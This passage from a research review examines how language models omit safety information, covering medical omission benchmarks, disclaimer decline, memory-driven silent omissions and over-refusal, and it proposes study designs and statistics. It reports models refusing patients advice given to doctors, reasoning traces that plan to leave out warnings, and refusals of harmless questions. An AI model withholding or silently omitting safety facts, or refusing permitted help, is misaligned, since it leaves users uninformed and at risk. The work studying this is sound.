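Political censorship is an example of deliberate omission. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are widely known for avoiding subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Some of these models show users their reasoning before they answer.

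This allows the reasoning to be compared with the answer without access to the weights. If the reasoning describes the killings and the answer leaves them out, the knowledge is withheld. If the reasoning doesn't mention them either, the model may lack the knowledge, or training may have changed the reasoning as well as the answer. The comparison also can't identify what caused the omission. Labellers may have preferred evasive answers, the developer may have written a policy, or separate software may have blocked part of the reply.

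Researchers could use the same method for safety warnings by asking a reasoning model many questions about generators and counting how often carbon monoxide appears in its reasoning but not in its answer. A large count would suggest that the model had retrieved the fact and then left it out, perhaps because its training favoured brevity. If the reasoning never mentioned the gas, that would suggest the model had not retrieved the fact at all.

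### Facts that nobody asks for

That earlier failure is the hardest case to classify. A fact may remain in the weights even when ordinary questions no longer elicit it. Jain and colleagues divide a prompt into two parts, one that determines which ability the model should use and another that supplies the material for it. A question about rain calls for advice on shelter. If no training example connects shelter with fumes, the model may never draw on what it knows about carbon monoxide, even though it would answer correctly if asked about the gas.

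Rarity may make this worse. In a toy experiment by Li and colleagues, a tiny model trained on artificial sequences represented patterns less distinctly when they were scarce in its training data. The researchers didn't test whether real facts become hard to retrieve. None of these studies tracked a safety fact through preference training to see whether it became harder to retrieve when labellers never asked about it.

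Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems probably have. Jin and colleagues used larger ones, but tested only biology and cybersecurity. The other studies covered toxic language, simple facts, refusals and artificial tasks. A larger model might store the same fact in more places, which could make the fact harder to erase, whether by accident or on purpose.

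The evidence suggests that developers shouldn't treat a model's refusal to give misusable information as proof that it lacks the knowledge. This matters most when they publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Filtering or removal gives stronger protection, at least for specialised subjects, although giving the model a search tool can weaken that protection.

Protective information can persist in the same way. If labellers' choices have made an assistant stop mentioning carbon monoxide, the fact is probably still in its weights, so developers could restore the warning without new pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data could do more lasting damage. A developer who removes text about poisonous gases should check afterwards that the model can still warn someone against running a generator in the garage.

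## How often deployed models leave out safety information

A fact stored in a model's weights doesn't help a user if the model leaves it out of its answer. Several groups have measured how often deployed models leave out information, mostly in medicine, where doctors can list in advance what a good answer should contain. Their figures range from 4% to more than 70%, largely because each group used its own cases and definition of an omission.

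### The same case from a patient and a doctor

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models tell patients less than they tell doctors. Gringras, a physician at Harvard, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and publicly registered the hypotheses before the main experiment. Each of six models answered every scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 answers.

Six of the scenarios are controls where caution is the right response. In the rest, clinical advice conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. Something prevents the user from following the standard advice, such as their doctor being unavailable, and a refusal would leave a specific medical risk unaddressed. Gringras also required each scenario to have triggered a cautious response in at least four models during pilot tests.

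Graders gave each answer two scores. Omission harm runs from 0, for an answer that offers the user a workable way forward, to 4, for a complete refusal to engage. Commission harm runs from 0 to 3 and measures dangerous statements. Gringras also listed six to eight critical actions for each scenario while writing it, and marked the ones that conflict with safety training.

The scenarios include 22 pairs, each presenting the same case once from a patient and once from a doctor. A model that gives the safety information only to the doctor is withholding it from the patient, but a model that leaves it out of both answers may not have learned it.

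### Ten days of pills

In one pair, a patient has taken 2 mg of the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) three times a day for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, a new one can't see them for six weeks, and their GP won't prescribe the drug. They have ten days of pills left, know that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and ask for a schedule to taper off safely.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers. It warned that stopping suddenly at this dose is dangerous, listed the signs of an emergency, and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription, such as through the retired psychiatrist's office or an urgent care clinic. When an attending psychiatrist asked about the same case, all five answers gave a schedule and suggested the drug carbamazepine to prevent seizures. The average omission score was 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the doctor.

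Opus clearly had the knowledge to give the patient a taper schedule and withheld those instructions, but it did warn the patient about seizures. It is also unclear whether the schedule would have made the patient safer. All five answers to the psychiatrist said that a ten-day taper is unsafe or unsupported by evidence, and two received a point for commission harm. The benchmark's reference answer treats such a taper as an incomplete emergency measure, and Gringras says that nobody has yet settled whether that answer is clinically adequate.

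### How large the gap is

Answers to patients scored an average of 0.38 points higher for omission than answers to doctors, across the pairs and five of the models. That is equivalent to one extra point in about two of every five pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers using a detailed protocol that Gringras wrote. With a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and a different rubric, the gap was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36).

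Gringras excluded the sixth model, GPT-5.2, because it returned no visible text for 73 of the 220 doctors' questions in the main run. In 72 of these cases, it had used its full allowance of 2,048 output tokens.

The lists of critical actions show what patients were missing. The table gives the share of these actions covered in 398 answers to eight of the pairs, with half credit for partial coverage.

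| Type of critical action | Patient asks | Doctor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Collides with safety training, such as giving a taper schedule | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Does not collide, such as warning against stopping suddenly | 71.2% | 72.9% |

The models therefore gave patients 13.1 percentage points less of the advice that conflicts with safety training, and about the same amount of everything else. If the models had simply written worse answers for patients, the figures in both rows should have fallen.

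The second row is more relevant to missing warnings. Its actions are uncontroversial, yet the models missed more than a quarter of them even when a doctor asked. A conflict with safety training can't easily explain these omissions, and their rate is about twice the gap between patients and doctors in the first row.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Gringras chose scenarios that provoke a conflict, so the rates don't apply to ordinary medical questions. The Opus grader gave 30.7% of 785 answers a score of 2 or more for omission harm. Its average score on the control scenarios, where caution was correct, was 1.15, close to the six models' overall average of about 1.13. Most of the excess on the controls came from Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 3 on ten answers.

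The patient and doctor versions differ in more than who is asking. The doctor writes in a professional style, makes a different kind of request, and implies that a clinician will supervise the treatment. At least one clinical detail also differs in every pair, and in 14 of the 22 pairs the grader compared the two versions with different reference answers. The gap was almost the same in the eight pairs with a shared reference answer (0.365, against 0.386 in the others), so the different reference answers probably matter little, but the other differences could still contribute to the gap. A developer might reasonably want a model to give a drug schedule only where a doctor will oversee the treatment, although in these scenarios the patient has trouble finding a doctor.

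When Opus graded the answers, including its own, its own gap was the largest of the five models, at 0.65. Three other graders put Opus's gap between 0.05 and 0.09. Under Gemini 3 Flash's grading, Llama 4 had the largest gap, at 0.83. Llama 4's gap accounts for about three quarters of the average gap of 0.22, and the other four models average about 0.07.

The two graders agree that there is a gap but disagree about which models show it. This matters because Gringras classes Llama 4 as incompetent, since it did badly with both patients and doctors, and treats Opus as the clearest example of withheld knowledge. The alprazolam answers support that reading of Opus in one case, but Opus's average gap depends on its own grading. Opus also graded the critical actions, and nobody checked those grades independently. If the eight pairs count as the independent units, a contrast as large as the one between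 the table's two rows would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The graders disagreed about individual answers as well. Opus found some omission harm in 551 answers that both models graded, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.6% of these 0. Much of the difference comes from Gemini's rubric, which allows at most 1 point for omission if the answer offers at least one practical step. A refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department can therefore score 0. Gemini gave 0 to Opus's refusals in the alprazolam case, as did two physicians who applied the same rubric to one of them.

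The physicians graded 100 answers, and their scores agreed with Gemini's about as well as with each other's. That makes it unlikely that Gemini's scores merely reflect poor grading, but it doesn't validate the Opus scores. Opus scored only seven of the 100 answers, giving them an average of 1.43, while the physicians' averages for those seven were 0.14 and 0.00.

Language models often agree only weakly when they grade medical answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models label the kind of treatment each answer recommended. The models' average agreement score was 0.118, barely above chance, and changing the grader could reverse a statistically significant result.

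Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap, and ranked the models using public information about how their developers had trained them. The correlation between this ranking and the gap was 0.10, which doesn't support the prediction. With only five models, a correlation below 0.90 would not have been statistically significant, so the test doesn't rule the prediction out either. On Gemini's scores, the model ranked lowest for safety training had the largest gap.

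The records also have problems. Gringras discloses that 540 of the 785 scores come from a pilot run that the registered plan had excluded, and that for the other 245 only the omission scores remain, without the grader's reasons.

### Advice missing from real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering minor details to protect the patients. The questions covered ten specialties, and none was written to provoke a refusal. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. A model makes an omission when it fails to recommend an action that the physicians rated appropriate.

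In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, the best model made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. The paper's abstract and Gringras both give this as a share of errors in general, but the results section puts omissions at 50.2% of all harmful errors. A program that picked actions at random would have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, so the way the researchers built and rated the list of actions explains much of the 76.6% figure.

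Wu and colleagues also report how often a model recommended every action whose absence could cause at least moderate harm. The best model did so in 67.1% of cases and the worst in 28.2%, so models left out at least one such action in 33% to 72% of cases. This is the highest omission rate in any of these studies, partly because a single missing action makes the whole answer count as incomplete.

Ten internists who answered 30 of the cases with ordinary reference works but no AI left out more than the average model, which did better on this measure by 15.6 percentage points. A high omission rate is therefore weak evidence that training has removed anything from a model, since the doctors had no such training and omitted more.

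Models that avoided doubtful recommendations tended to miss more of the essential ones. Across 177 single models and combinations of models, the correlation between restraint and completeness was −0.69. This suggests that if graders mark answers down for recommending unnecessary tests, training may also make models leave out some necessary ones, even if the graders don't dislike warnings.

A later version of the study reports that the language model used to match each answer to the list of rated actions agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. But the model often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also think some of the tested models may have treated counselling and follow-up as outside their task, even when the prompt asked for them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a panel of language models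 for grading medical answers, reports that the highest rate of potential severe harm in the later version was 24.6%, among 20 language models and four clinical tools.

In all these cases the user is a doctor, who can notice a gap and fill it. The later version also includes a randomised trial in which physicians worked with a GPT-5.4 assistant. Their plans improved but still left out many of the assistant's sound recommendations, so a patient can miss out on advice even when the model gives it.

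### Answers to people in distress

People asking about their own mental health are less able to notice when an answer leaves out safety information. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 2,075 such questions. They built each question from a user background, a topic, a situation and a tone, then had GPT-4o write it as a short first-person message. About 29% of the situations came from real posts on support forums.

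Three people read every answer and marked whether it lacked clinically important content, including safety guidance that the user hadn't asked for. A team of experts settled their disagreements. This content is close to the definition of a critical item, except that the readers judged what each answer needed without a list fixed in advance.

They found omissions in 13.2% of the answers and false or invented content in 6.5%. The omission rate varied widely by topic.

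| Topic | Questions | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 36.2% |
| Living with depression | 348 | 18.7% |
| Living with anxiety | 300 | 14.0% |
| Medication | 174 | 13.2% |
| Other mental or physical conditions alongside | 189 | 3.7% |

The model left out important guidance most often where an omission could do the most harm. That may be partly because answers about suicide need to include more, such as a crisis line. The overall rate depends on the mix of topics, and would fall to about 11% without the crisis questions.

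Ni and colleagues then matched questions that led to omissions with similar ones that didn't. In the questions that led to omissions, the descriptions of the situation were longer (21.6 words against 12.9) and harder to read. The user's stated age, gender or education made no measurable difference. These results fit better with a model that misses important details in complicated descriptions than with one that withholds information from particular groups, although matching can't prove that the wording caused the omissions.

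The study covers one model, and a different model wrote the questions. For comparison, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5–13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions were unsafe. That figure includes every kind of unsafe answer.

### When a disclaimer disappears

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from language models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025, and searched the answers for statements that the model isn't a doctor or can't give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

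The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the 2025 figure is an average across four models from different companies. Disclaimer rates also varied between developers. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26–69% of the images, depending on the type. If it counts equally with the other three models, the 2025 average is about 10%, which is still a large decline but a smaller one than reported.

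A disclaimer is different from information about a specific danger. "I am not a doctor" is true of every answer, so a reader can't learn from it that two particular medicines are dangerous together. An answer can also name that interaction without including a disclaimer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so its disclaimers were a poor guide to where a mistake could cause physical harm.

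The count also excluded advice to see a doctor. "Ask your pharmacist before you combine these" did not count as a disclaimer, even though it is useful advice. The researchers did not measure whether such advice became rarer.

A disclaimer might still prompt readers to check an answer, at least until they learn to skip it. Zhou and colleagues found that readers were much more likely to check an answer that opened with an expression of doubt. If disclaimers have a similar effect, removing them could lead people to act on incomplete answers they would otherwise have checked.

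The cause of the decline is unknown. Labellers may have preferred answers without boilerplate, which would fit their slight dislike of hedging. Developers may also have deliberately removed disclaimers as models improved. For images, the models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the trend to any particular change, because companies don't publish how these safety features work.

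### Everyday decisions outside medicine

The generator reply comes from the broadest of these tests. Cahyono collected 100 questions from 25 areas of everyday life, including money, law and home safety. For each question, the assistant's memory holds facts about the user that create a risk, such as an attached garage, and that the question doesn't mention. Two language models graded each answer, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

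Five models left out at least one critical item in 4% to 16% of their answers when their memory held only the relevant facts. The rate rose for all five when the memory also included the user's preference for short, simple answers.

| Model | Relevant facts only | With a stored wish for short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
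| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the omissions in the last column were silent, meaning the response gave no sign that anything had been left out. A user who once asked for a shorter recipe would have no way of knowing that the model later left out a warning about fumes because of that preference.

Answers written with a cue about the user in memory, such as a wish for brevity or a tendency to get anxious, missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers without one. Most of this increase came from length, since the difference was only 3 points among answers of equal length. Short answers can include the critical information, however. With the same preference stored, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and said to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

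Some models' reasoning traces included plans to leave information out. When the memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, 78% of DeepSeek's traces included a plan to omit information for that reason, compared with 1% when the memory held only the relevant facts. With the first kind of memory, 18 of DeepSeek's answers missed a critical item, and 16 of those followed such a plan. The traces usually mentioned leaving out "numbers" or "scary details" and rarely named the critical item. In one case, the plan was to avoid numbers with a user who was buying a house near a river, and the answer didn't mention that flood insurance usually starts only after 30 days.

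These omissions could often be avoided. Cahyono tested a harder condition, in which an anxious user also asked for a simple answer, and DeepSeek missed a critical item in 47% of its answers. The rate fell to 19% when DeepSeek first listed what the user had to know, without seeing the user's traits, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points. DeepSeek therefore had most of the information it had left out and could express it simply.

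It is less clear whether the omissions would change what people do. GPT-6 Luna played the user, read each reply and stated a plan, which another model then judged. Luna's plans were harmful or uninformed 20% of the time with neutral memory and 22% of the time when the replies were shaped by a preference for short answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The highest rate was 23%, for an anxious user who also preferred short answers.

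GPT-6 Luna is a poor substitute for a householder who has never heard of generator fumes, because it can supply the missing fact itself. In at least 86% of cases, it also answered that it would check before acting. Cahyono leaves open whether human readers would make worse decisions. The questions also have limits, because one language model wrote them, another checked them, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in the subjects they cover.

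### Refusing a harmless question

Over-refusal is a different problem from silent omission. An assistant that declines to answer leaves out every critical item, but the user can see that something is missing and look elsewhere.

How often models refuse harmless questions depends on the subject. *SSP-Bench* (2026) includes harmless questions close to the boundary of what models should refuse. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models answered only 78–84% of them and refused the rest. Across the tested models, the average refusal rate was highest for questions about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and low for questions about illegal activities (3.3%). None of these categories is about household dangers, so the figures don't show how often a model would refuse a question about carbon monoxide.

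Models that handled dangerous requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. The Qwen models scored 98–99% for safety. For questions about biological research, however, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusing more harmless questions did not always add protection. It used Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, to measure how well refusals separate the two. A model that refuses 60% of both scores zero.

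Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in that test and scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. So a high refusal rate may mean a model withholds both information that could be misused and information that protects people, because it can't distinguish between the two.

### Comparing the rates

The table compares the omission rates and shows what each research group counted, how it chose its cases and who graded the answers. It leaves out refusal rates because they measure something else.

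| Study | What was missing, and how often | Denominator | Grader | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Omission harm of 2 or more: 30.7% | 785 answers from six models | Claude Opus 4.6, which also graded itself | A physician wrote them to provoke a conflict with safety training |
| Wu and colleagues, first version | At least one important action: 33–72%, depending on the model | 100 cases for each of 31 models | Comparison with actions rated by physicians | Real questions from doctors, selected for detail and clinical significance |
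| Ni and colleagues | Important clinical or safety content: 13.2% | 2,075 answers from one model | Three people, with experts settling disagreements | Generated from combinations of topic, situation, tone and background |
| Sharma and colleagues | A disclaimer: 99% | Answers from four 2025 models to 500 questions, each asked three times | Phrase search and manual review | Common online searches, reviewed by a physician |
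| Cahyono | At least one critical item: 4–16%, depending on the model | 200 answers per model | Two language models that had to agree | A language model wrote them around a risk the question doesn't mention |

The rates can't be averaged because the studies applied different standards. Wu and colleagues expected a full specialist consultation, whereas Cahyono required only two or three items and ignored any omission on which the graders disagreed. Cahyono's 4–16% is the most relevant figure for someone who asks an ordinary question without realising it involves a danger, but it has the least support from human experts. Ni and colleagues relied on human readers but tested only one model.

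Many of the tested models are also out of date. Gringras reports results as of February 2026, and newer models have since followed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Ni and colleagues tested only Llama 3.3, which is older than any of these. The newest models in the disclaimer study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Cahyono tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but chose inexpensive ones, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

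GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest omission rates in that test, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest. Age may not be the reason, because the three models come from different companies and probably differ in size.

### What the rates cannot say about labellers

All of these studies tested finished models. None compared a model's answers before and after preference training, or trained two copies on labels from different people, so the omissions they found could have arisen at any stage.

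In the alprazolam case, the model may have refused the patient's request for a drug schedule because labellers preferred such refusals, because Anthropic wrote a rule or trained it on principles that led to refusal, or because it extended a habit of caution learned from other requests. Gringras suggests that training punishes harmful statements more than it punishes omissions, but acknowledges that the data don't test this, because outsiders can't see the developers' training signals. OpenAI's move to grading what an answer contains could also change the balance between the two in its own models.

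Other omissions have less to do with caution. Llama 4 may not have known what to tell the patient or the doctor. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's blank answers came when it had used up its token allowance, possibly because of a limit Gringras had set. In Cahyono's test, a stored preference caused already-trained models to leave out warnings. Preference training may have taught those models to follow requests for brevity, but that is different from teaching them a labeller's dislike of warnings.

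Wu and colleagues compared their scores for each model with its standing on LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better answer. Models that people preferred tended to make less harmful recommendations overall, with a correlation of 0.64. But popularity did not predict whether a model recommended every important action, which suggests that voters did not strongly favour either omission or thoroughness. This evidence is indirect, because more capable models tend to do well on many tests and few LMArena voters were judging specialist medical advice.

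A comparison with the base model would be more informative, because the assistant's error rate alone doesn't show whether training made it safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed a critical item in 16% of its answers with neutral memory. Training made it safer on this measure if its base model, prompted to answer the same questions, would have missed one in 30% of its answers, but less safe if the base model would have missed one in only 5%.

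## How to measure the omissions that training causes

Outsiders can't test the base model behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Researchers who have each version of a model can ask every version the same questions and see at which stage the omissions appear. To find out whether labellers caused a change, researchers would also have to train copies of the model on different labels.

### Questions and critical items

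The study should begin with a random sample of real questions, and readers should pick out those that involve a hazard. They have to judge this from the situation, because someone who asks how to keep rain off a generator doesn't mention a danger. If 2% of questions involve a hazard, readers will have to go through about 15,000 to find 300 that do.

Scenarios should be selected without regard to how models answer them. Gringras chose scenarios that provoke caution, which suits a study of caution but inflates the omission rate.

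Experts then list the critical items for each question before they see any answer. A fire officer and a poisons specialist might each make a list for the generator question, and the researchers could keep only the items that both named. Each item must be specific enough to mark as present or absent, such as "keep it outdoors and away from windows" rather than "be careful with generators".

Gringras and Wu and colleagues have already carried out part of this design, but only on finished models.

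### The same model at each stage

Next, the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after preference training each answer every question. The base model needs a few sample questions and answers in its prompt to show it the format. These samples should not involve hazards, because the base model will probably add warnings to its answers if the samples contain them. All three versions should get the same samples, and the two tuned versions should also answer without them, as they would for ordinary users.

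In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under study. Temperature is the setting that controls how freely a model chooses among likely tokens. The limit on output tokens should also be high, since a low limit can cut off a warning that the model would have given.

Graders receive the answers in random order without knowing which version produced them. A base model's rougher style may still reveal which answers are its own, so graders should mark each critical item separately rather than give an overall impression. Overall verdicts can also contradict the marks for individual items. Claude Opus 4.6, as Gringras's grader, tagged 329 answers as addressing every critical action, yet it had marked at least one action as missed in 98 of them.

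Graders should count false statements and needless warnings too. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by reciting every danger it knows.

Researchers then return to each omission and ask the same version about the fact in a neutral format. They could do this in steps:

1. Repeat the original question and add, "Is anything about this dangerous?"
2. Ask directly what gases a running petrol generator gives off.
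3. Offer several possible answers of similar length and ask which is correct.

If the model names carbon monoxide at the first step, it had the knowledge and left it out. If it repeatedly fails all three steps, the knowledge is probably absent. Success at the third step alone is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can guess. Running these steps on every version of the model would also show whether a fact became harder to retrieve during preference training.

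### How many questions the study needs

Suppose the supervised version omits a critical item in 10% of its answers and the preference-trained version does so in 15%. The number of answers needed to detect this difference comes from a standard formula, which *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* applies to clinical trials. For two rates a and b with average m, it gives

answers per version = [ 1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) ]² ÷ (a − b)²

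The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 10% and 15%, the study needs about 685 independent answers from each version.

Researchers usually need fewer if both versions answer the same questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, includes McNemar's test for such pairs. The test ignores questions on which both versions omit an item or neither does, and uses only the discordant questions, where exactly one of them does. If d is the share of discordant questions and g is the difference between the two omission rates, then

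questions = [ 1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²) ]² ÷ g²

*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a comparison of two ways to screen cancer patients in Nairobi, used this formula to choose its sample size. For omission rates of 10% and 15%, it gives:

| Questions on which exactly one version omits an item | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 22% (the versions' omissions are unrelated) | 688 |
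| 15% | 469 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 5% (the smallest possible share) | 155 |

With 312 questions, the result depends on about 31 discordant ones, in which only one version omits the item. On average, the preference-trained version would omit it in 23 of these and the supervised version in the other eight.

Collecting several answers to each question also helps, because it averages out the randomness in what a model writes. In one of Miller's worked examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Beyond a certain number of answers per question, only new questions add precision.

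Researchers learn less from ten questions about generators than from ten questions about different hazards. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Researchers who planned a study from such figures would need roughly three to six times as many questions as they expected. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related questions as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

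Each additional comparison also adds another chance of a false positive. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were no longer statistically significant. He had to treat the scores as unpaired because question-level results were not public, and a paired analysis might have found some of those gaps significant. An omission study should therefore name its main comparison in advance and publish its results for each question.

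A test might also find no omissions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three for such cases: if an event never occurs in n observations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Finding no omissions in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The article also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. If the grader catches only 15% of omissions and never flags one wrongly, the upper limit for 300 answers with no flagged omissions rises to almost 7%.

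### When the grader misses omissions

Suppose a model omits a critical item in 20% of its answers. Its grader flags 15% of those omissions and also raises a false alarm on 2% of complete answers. The reported omission rate is then

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.046

or 4.6%, less than a quarter of the true rate. If researchers know the grader's detection rate and false alarm rate, they can work backwards with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits omissions:

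true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is 0.026 ÷ 0.13, or 20%. But when the grader is weak, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate changes the answer a lot. The table compares this grader with one that catches 90% of omissions. In both cases the true omission rate is 20% and the true false alarm rate is 2%.

| False alarm rate the researchers assume | Corrected rate, grader that catches 15% | Corrected rate, grader that catches 90% |
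|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 21% |
| 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 3% | 13% | 19% |
| 4% | 5% | 18% |

The false alarm rate has to come from a calibration set, a group of answers that both experts and the grader have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. Their formula concerns correct answers, but it works equally well for omissions:

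variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/c + t² × D(1 − D)/o ] ÷ (D − F)²

Here p is the reported rate over n answers, t is the corrected rate, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. The calibration set contains c complete answers and o omissions.

With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 answers of each kind, the weak grader's 95% margin of error is about ±22 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. The strong grader's margin is about ±4 points. If experts marked 200 random answers without an automatic grader, the margin would be ±5.5 points. Lee and colleagues also find that human grading alone is sometimes more precise than a corrected automatic score.

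A weak grader also makes it much harder to compare versions. True rates of 10% and 15% would appear as 3.3% and 3.95%, and researchers would need about 13,000 independent answers per version to tell them apart.

The correction can't help if the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested graders on AI agents that handle transactions, one grader reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

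Correcting for a grader's errors works better when the grader is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. Its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of whole papers and varied the classifier's error rates at the same time. An omission study could do the same, with groups of questions about one hazard in place of papers.

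Researchers disagree about whether one calibration set can serve several models. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid for a new set of answers if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that the errors often also depend on which model wrote the answer. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Sharing one calibration set there could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

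Versions of one model could differ in the same way. Suppose a grader catches 30% of omissions in the base model's rough answers but only 15% in the preference-trained version's fluent ones, and wrongly flags 2% of complete answers from each. Suppose also that training raised the true omission rate from 20% to 30%. If researchers apply the base model's calibration to both versions, they will estimate that the rate fell from 20% to 14%.

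Experts therefore need to mark a sample of answers from each version. Fiedler's simulations favour a method that starts from the experts' average on this sample. It then adjusts this average by part of the difference between the automatic grader's average on all the answers and its average on the sample. The method's intervals stayed accurate even with weak graders, but it needs more expert labels than a shared calibration does.

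Using more than one automatic grader gives a further check. Liu and colleagues used several language models to look for omissions that could harm a patient, and the average number found depended on which model did the grading. Agreement between graders doesn't prove they are accurate, because they may all miss the same omission.

### Copies that differ only in their labels

If the preference-trained version omits more than the supervised one, something in preference training is responsible. It could be the labellers, the written rules, an AI grader or the choice of prompts. To isolate the labellers' effect, researchers would train several copies of the supervised model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only who chose between the answers and what instructions those people had.

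| | Ordinary instructions | Told to credit safety facts that nobody requested |
|---|---|---|
| **General labellers** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Labellers who know the hazards** | Copy C | Copy D |

If A omits more than C, the labellers' knowledge matters. If A omits more than B, instructions alone can recover some of the missing warnings, much more cheaply than hiring experts would. If B still omits more than D, general labellers can't credit facts they don't know, whatever their instructions.

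Some of the pairs should differ only in whether they contain a critical item, so researchers can measure each group's preference directly. They can then use the Bradley-Terry formula and the training pressure β to predict how much the omission rate should change. If these predictions proved accurate, auditors could estimate a dataset's effect from its labels without training a model on it.

The test questions should include hazards that never appeared in training. A copy trained on comparisons about generators may learn to warn about generators but not about using charcoal grills indoors.

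Developers often repeat the cycle with new answers from the partly trained model. If the experiment did the same, the copies would soon be learning from different answers as well as different labels. A single round of DPO on fixed pairs would avoid this confound, but it would resemble commercial training less closely.

The experiment also needs a null test and a positive control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test in which researchers compare two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when there is no true effect. For training, the equivalent would be to compare two copies of the model trained on the same labels in different random orders. The positive control could be a copy trained on labels that always favour the answer with the critical item. If even that copy doesn't omit fewer critical items,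 the training was too weak to show anything about labellers.

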